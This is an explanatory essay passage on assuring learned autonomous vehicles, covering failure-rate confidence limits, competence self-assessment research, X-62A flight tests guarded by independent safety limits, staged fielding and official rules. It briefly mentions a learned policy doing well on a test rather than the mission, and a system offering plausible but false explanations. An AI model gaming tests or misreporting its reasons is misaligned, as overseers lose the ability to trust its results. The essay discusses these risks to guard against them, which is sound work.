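If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of 60 independent missions without a failure would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

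(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The drone could therefore still fail on about one mission in 20. After one failure in 60 missions, the limit would be 7.7%, and the drone would need to reach 93 missions in total without a second failure to bring it back to 5%. To show that it fails on fewer than one mission in 1,000, the drone would have to fly 2,995 missions without a failure, which would take about two years at four missions a day.

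The limit also applies only to missions like those flown, and the number of relevant missions may be much smaller than 60:

| What the operator learns about the 60 missions | Missions that count | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent and resemble the planned missions | 60 | 4.9% |
| Only 12 had winds as strong as those expected in winter | 12 | 22% |
| They took place on six days, and the day's weather decides whether the drone fails | 6 | 39% |
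| None took place below freezing, where the battery behaves differently | 0 | 100% |

An explanation can't reduce any of these percentages by itself. If it shows that the drone's behaviour depends on wind, the operator can no longer count the 48 calmer missions as evidence about winter and has to use a higher percentage. But it also tells the operator to test next in strong wind, where another 48 missions without a failure would lower the limit for windy missions from 22% to 4.9%.

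Test results can also mislead when the tests contain more of one situation than real missions do. Porter and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for mines on 200 test routes, half of them mined. It finds the mines on 99 of the 100 mined routes and correctly clears 95 of the other 100, so it is right on 97% of the test routes. But on real missions, an alarm would be correct 69% of the time if one route in ten had mines, and 17% of the time if one in 100 did.

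### Vehicles that estimate their own competence

Some researchers want vehicles to estimate before a mission how well they will perform. DARPA (2019) gives the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving vehicles on a rainy night. One reports that it can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy and has completed the task more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but has completed the task fewer than 100 times. If each accuracy figure came from about that many trials, the second vehicle would still be the better choice, since its true accuracy would probably be at least 95%. The rider would also need to know whether the trials took place in similar rain.

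Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, point out that methods for explaining decisions usually assume that the system is capable of the task in the first place. They propose five indicators of whether it is:

- **Expected outcome.** How likely is the vehicle to meet the user's standard?
- **Solver quality.** How good is its decision-making method for this task?
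- **Model quality.** How well do its predictions match reality?
- **Alignment.** Has it interpreted the user's wishes correctly?
- **Experience.** How has it done on similar tasks?

They worked out the first two in detail and tested them on a simulated delivery robot.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) added a way to update the estimate during a mission. Before starting, the robot simulates the task many times and compares the results with a standard set by the user, such as arriving within 60 seconds. This produces a score from 0 to 1, which the robot reports in words, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. The score depends on both how probable each result is and how far it is from the standard, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of success.

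Repeating all the simulations every few seconds would take too much computing, so the robot repeats them only when something unexpected happens. It adds up the probabilities of all the results that were less likely than the one it observed. For example, the supply drone's model might predict its charge halfway through a flight as follows:

| Charge halfway | Predicted probability |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 |
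| 55% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.15 |
| 45% | 0.05 |

If the drone measures 55%, the probabilities of the less likely results add up to 0.20. If it measures 50%, only one result is less likely, with a probability of 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the drone would run new simulations only in the second case.

Conlon and colleagues tested this in simulation and on a real robot, and the measure responded to unexpected observations. They also cite their earlier finding that people made better choices about when to rely on a robot if it reported its competence before the task. But a drone that detects a weak battery halfway through a valley may be unable to turn back. The method also monitors only the quantities its designers listed.

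Two papers describe further limits. *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) used data from a real robot that could find its way in corridors but not in laboratory rooms. In an unfamiliar place, the robot asked a person whether it was competent there and applied the answer to similar places, so it still depended on someone who knew. The robot in *Can you do this?* (2020) calculates its chance of completing a task from the success probabilities of the individual actions, all of which it must know beforehand. For example, five independent steps that each succeed 98% of the time give an overall chance of about 90%. This method cannot calculate the drone's chance of completing the winter mission if nobody knows how often it can land on snow.

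Researchers have since extended this work to learning-based aircraft. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) report that their competency estimates reflected changes in a drone's ability to achieve the critical outcomes of a multi-target surveillance mission.

Before including such a rating in the operating envelope, a test operator should compare past ratings with mission outcomes. If missions rated "good" failed as often as those rated "fair", the rating is no use as a condition for take-off. A rating for winter also depends on the drone's model of winter, which has the same gaps as any other simulation of flights nobody has made.

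### How test crews fly learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified F-16, shows how testers can fly a learned agent before they know its limits. Its main protection is an automatic system, independent of the agent, that disengages the agent near a limit. This system dates from the late 1990s, and the Test Pilot School kept it unchanged when adding learned agents. The chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that they were giving the aircraft to "completely unproven robots", yet every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

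The safety pilots on board can also disengage the agent. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they never had to during the 2023 dogfights between the X-62A and human-piloted F-16s. The team started with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. It changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Such changes make it harder to combine results across flights, because the flights before and after a change test different systems.

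In the 2025 missile-evasion tests, developers produced dozens of agents and moved the best from simple simulations to more detailed ones. Test pilot students watched these agents in a simulator before flying with them, according to Aerospace America. At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about six flights. The crew took off manually, selected an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". They took over again once the agent had dodged the simulated missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

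Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes 27 intercepts that agents flew in April against a real T-38 jet, which they followed with an infrared sensor instead of simulated target data. Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded and were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10.5%. A parallel programme put another developer's agent on the test aircraft. DARPA and the Air Force have since converted F-16s in which a pilot can use a switch to change between human and AI control.

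Engineers have also tested a gentler kind of limit on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's command with a safe one instead of taking over abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × safe command

Here λ is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. Suppose the pilot commands a roll towards a forbidden area at 20 degrees a second, while the safe command is to roll away at 10. With λ at 0.8, the aircraft rolls away at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 degrees a second.

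A human pilot tested Guardrails in 14 scenarios on five flights in September 2024 and tried to break the limits. In the published results, the aircraft stayed out of the forbidden area and within its altitude limits. It exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the system's model assumes. The model also ignores wind. Because a human was flying, these tests provide little evidence of how Guardrails would handle a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation of the X-62A in which a related safety filter supervised a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

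None of these public accounts mentions the crews receiving explanations of the agents' decisions. Lockheed Martin writes that the missile-evasion tests proved that people can monitor, understand and control agents in real time, but it doesn't explain how the crews came to understand them. It does mention algorithms that check whether an agent flies as it did in simulation, but such a check can only reveal a difference, not the reason for a manoeuvre. The crews may have received unpublished explanations. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that officials have withheld other details, including how often the AI won its dogfights.

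More has been published about trust. According to DARPA (2023), researchers on related flights with small jets used cockpit sensors to measure pilots' physical reactions for signs that they trusted the AI or didn't. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) reports that two test pilots and three test engineers rated their trust in another autonomous aircraft from 0 to 1. They rated it afterwards from recordings, so hindsight may have influenced the ratings. Neither measure shows whether a pilot's trust was justified.

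### Fielding a system in stages

Porter and colleagues recommend "graded autonomy with limited capability fielding" for systems that are too dangerous to test fully and too complex to simulate convincingly. The approach is modelled on the training of hospital doctors. A new doctor first performs low-risk tasks under supervision and says what they would do in harder cases. As the doctor proves competent, the tasks become riskier and the supervision decreases.

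An autonomous fighter could at first be approved for reconnaissance only. On those missions, it would also record when it would have used electronic attack. If evaluators found these decisions sound, they could approve electronic attack on condition that a person authorises each use. Unlike in an ordinary upgrade, the riskier capability would already be on board and need only approval.

The supply drone could begin with summer deliveries on known routes. On days when the wind exceeds the drone's limit and a helicopter makes the delivery, engineers could feed the drone the weather and load data and record which route it would have taken. This would give the operator many decisions to examine from real winter weather without risking a drone. But the record would not show how those flights would have gone. A drone might choose the valley for good reasons and then lack the thrust to climb out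 of it, so supervised flights would still be needed afterward.

The approach depends on automatic recording and on a policy that stays the same while evaluators collect evidence. Porter and colleagues therefore advise the US Department of Defense not to pursue systems that keep learning during operations, at least for now. They prefer saving new experiences for periodic retraining, followed by new tests. They also recommend that developers not know the exact scoring criteria or have access to the test sites for training, since a policy can otherwise learn to do well on the test rather than on the mission.

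### What two official rules ask for

Two official rules from the early 2020s are more specific about recording and operator understanding than about explaining individual decisions. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons but not unarmed vehicles such as the supply drone. It requires realistic testing and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also calls for technology and data sources that relevant staff can audit and explain, which falls short of requiring a reason for each action.

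For cars, UN Regulation No. 157 has governed automated lane keeping since January 2021. It requires a record of when the system is switched on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use the record to establish whether the system was driving, but not why it chose a manoeuvre. Both rules predate the 2026 flight tests, and newer ones may require more.

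### Whether to require explanations

The Air Current reports intense debate in aviation over how to assure the safety of learned systems. Porter and colleagues argue for requiring insight into how a system decides. With a black box, testers have no sound basis for conclusions about missions they haven't flown. They also can't tell a good decision from a lucky one, or a rare failure of a good policy from a predictable failure of a bad one. If nobody knows why a system failed, more training may not fix the problem and may disrupt behaviour that was reliable.

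The X-62A is the best argument for relying on performance tests and independent limits. Its crews flew agents safely without any publicly known explanations of the agents' decisions, because the crews' protection didn't depend on understanding the agents. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) provides similar evidence from small drones, where a safety system kept a learned controller within its limits although engineers hadn't trained the controller for safety. Requiring an explanation could even do harm if the explanation is false, or if it persuades operators to accept flawed policies, as some user studies suggest it might.

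Limits protect a vehicle only if it can do something safe when it reaches one. An F-16 at 20,000 feet can level off and hand control to a pilot. A supply drone in a narrow valley has no pilot on board, may have no radio contact and may not have room to turn. Staying within limits also doesn't make a system useful. A drone that turns back in every strong wind stays within its safety limits but doesn't deliver its medicine.

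The case for requiring explanations is therefore weakest when planned missions closely resemble the tested ones and the vehicle has a reliable fallback, and much stronger for the winter pass, where the operator has to extrapolate. A rule could require developers to supply the logs, the simulator and enough access to the policy for testers to check a suspected reason. The operator could then ask for the wind trials before the first winter delivery, and keep the pass closed to the drone if the developer refused. This would be more useful than requiring every drone to display a reason, which would achieve little even for the pass because a developer could comply with a plausible but false one.
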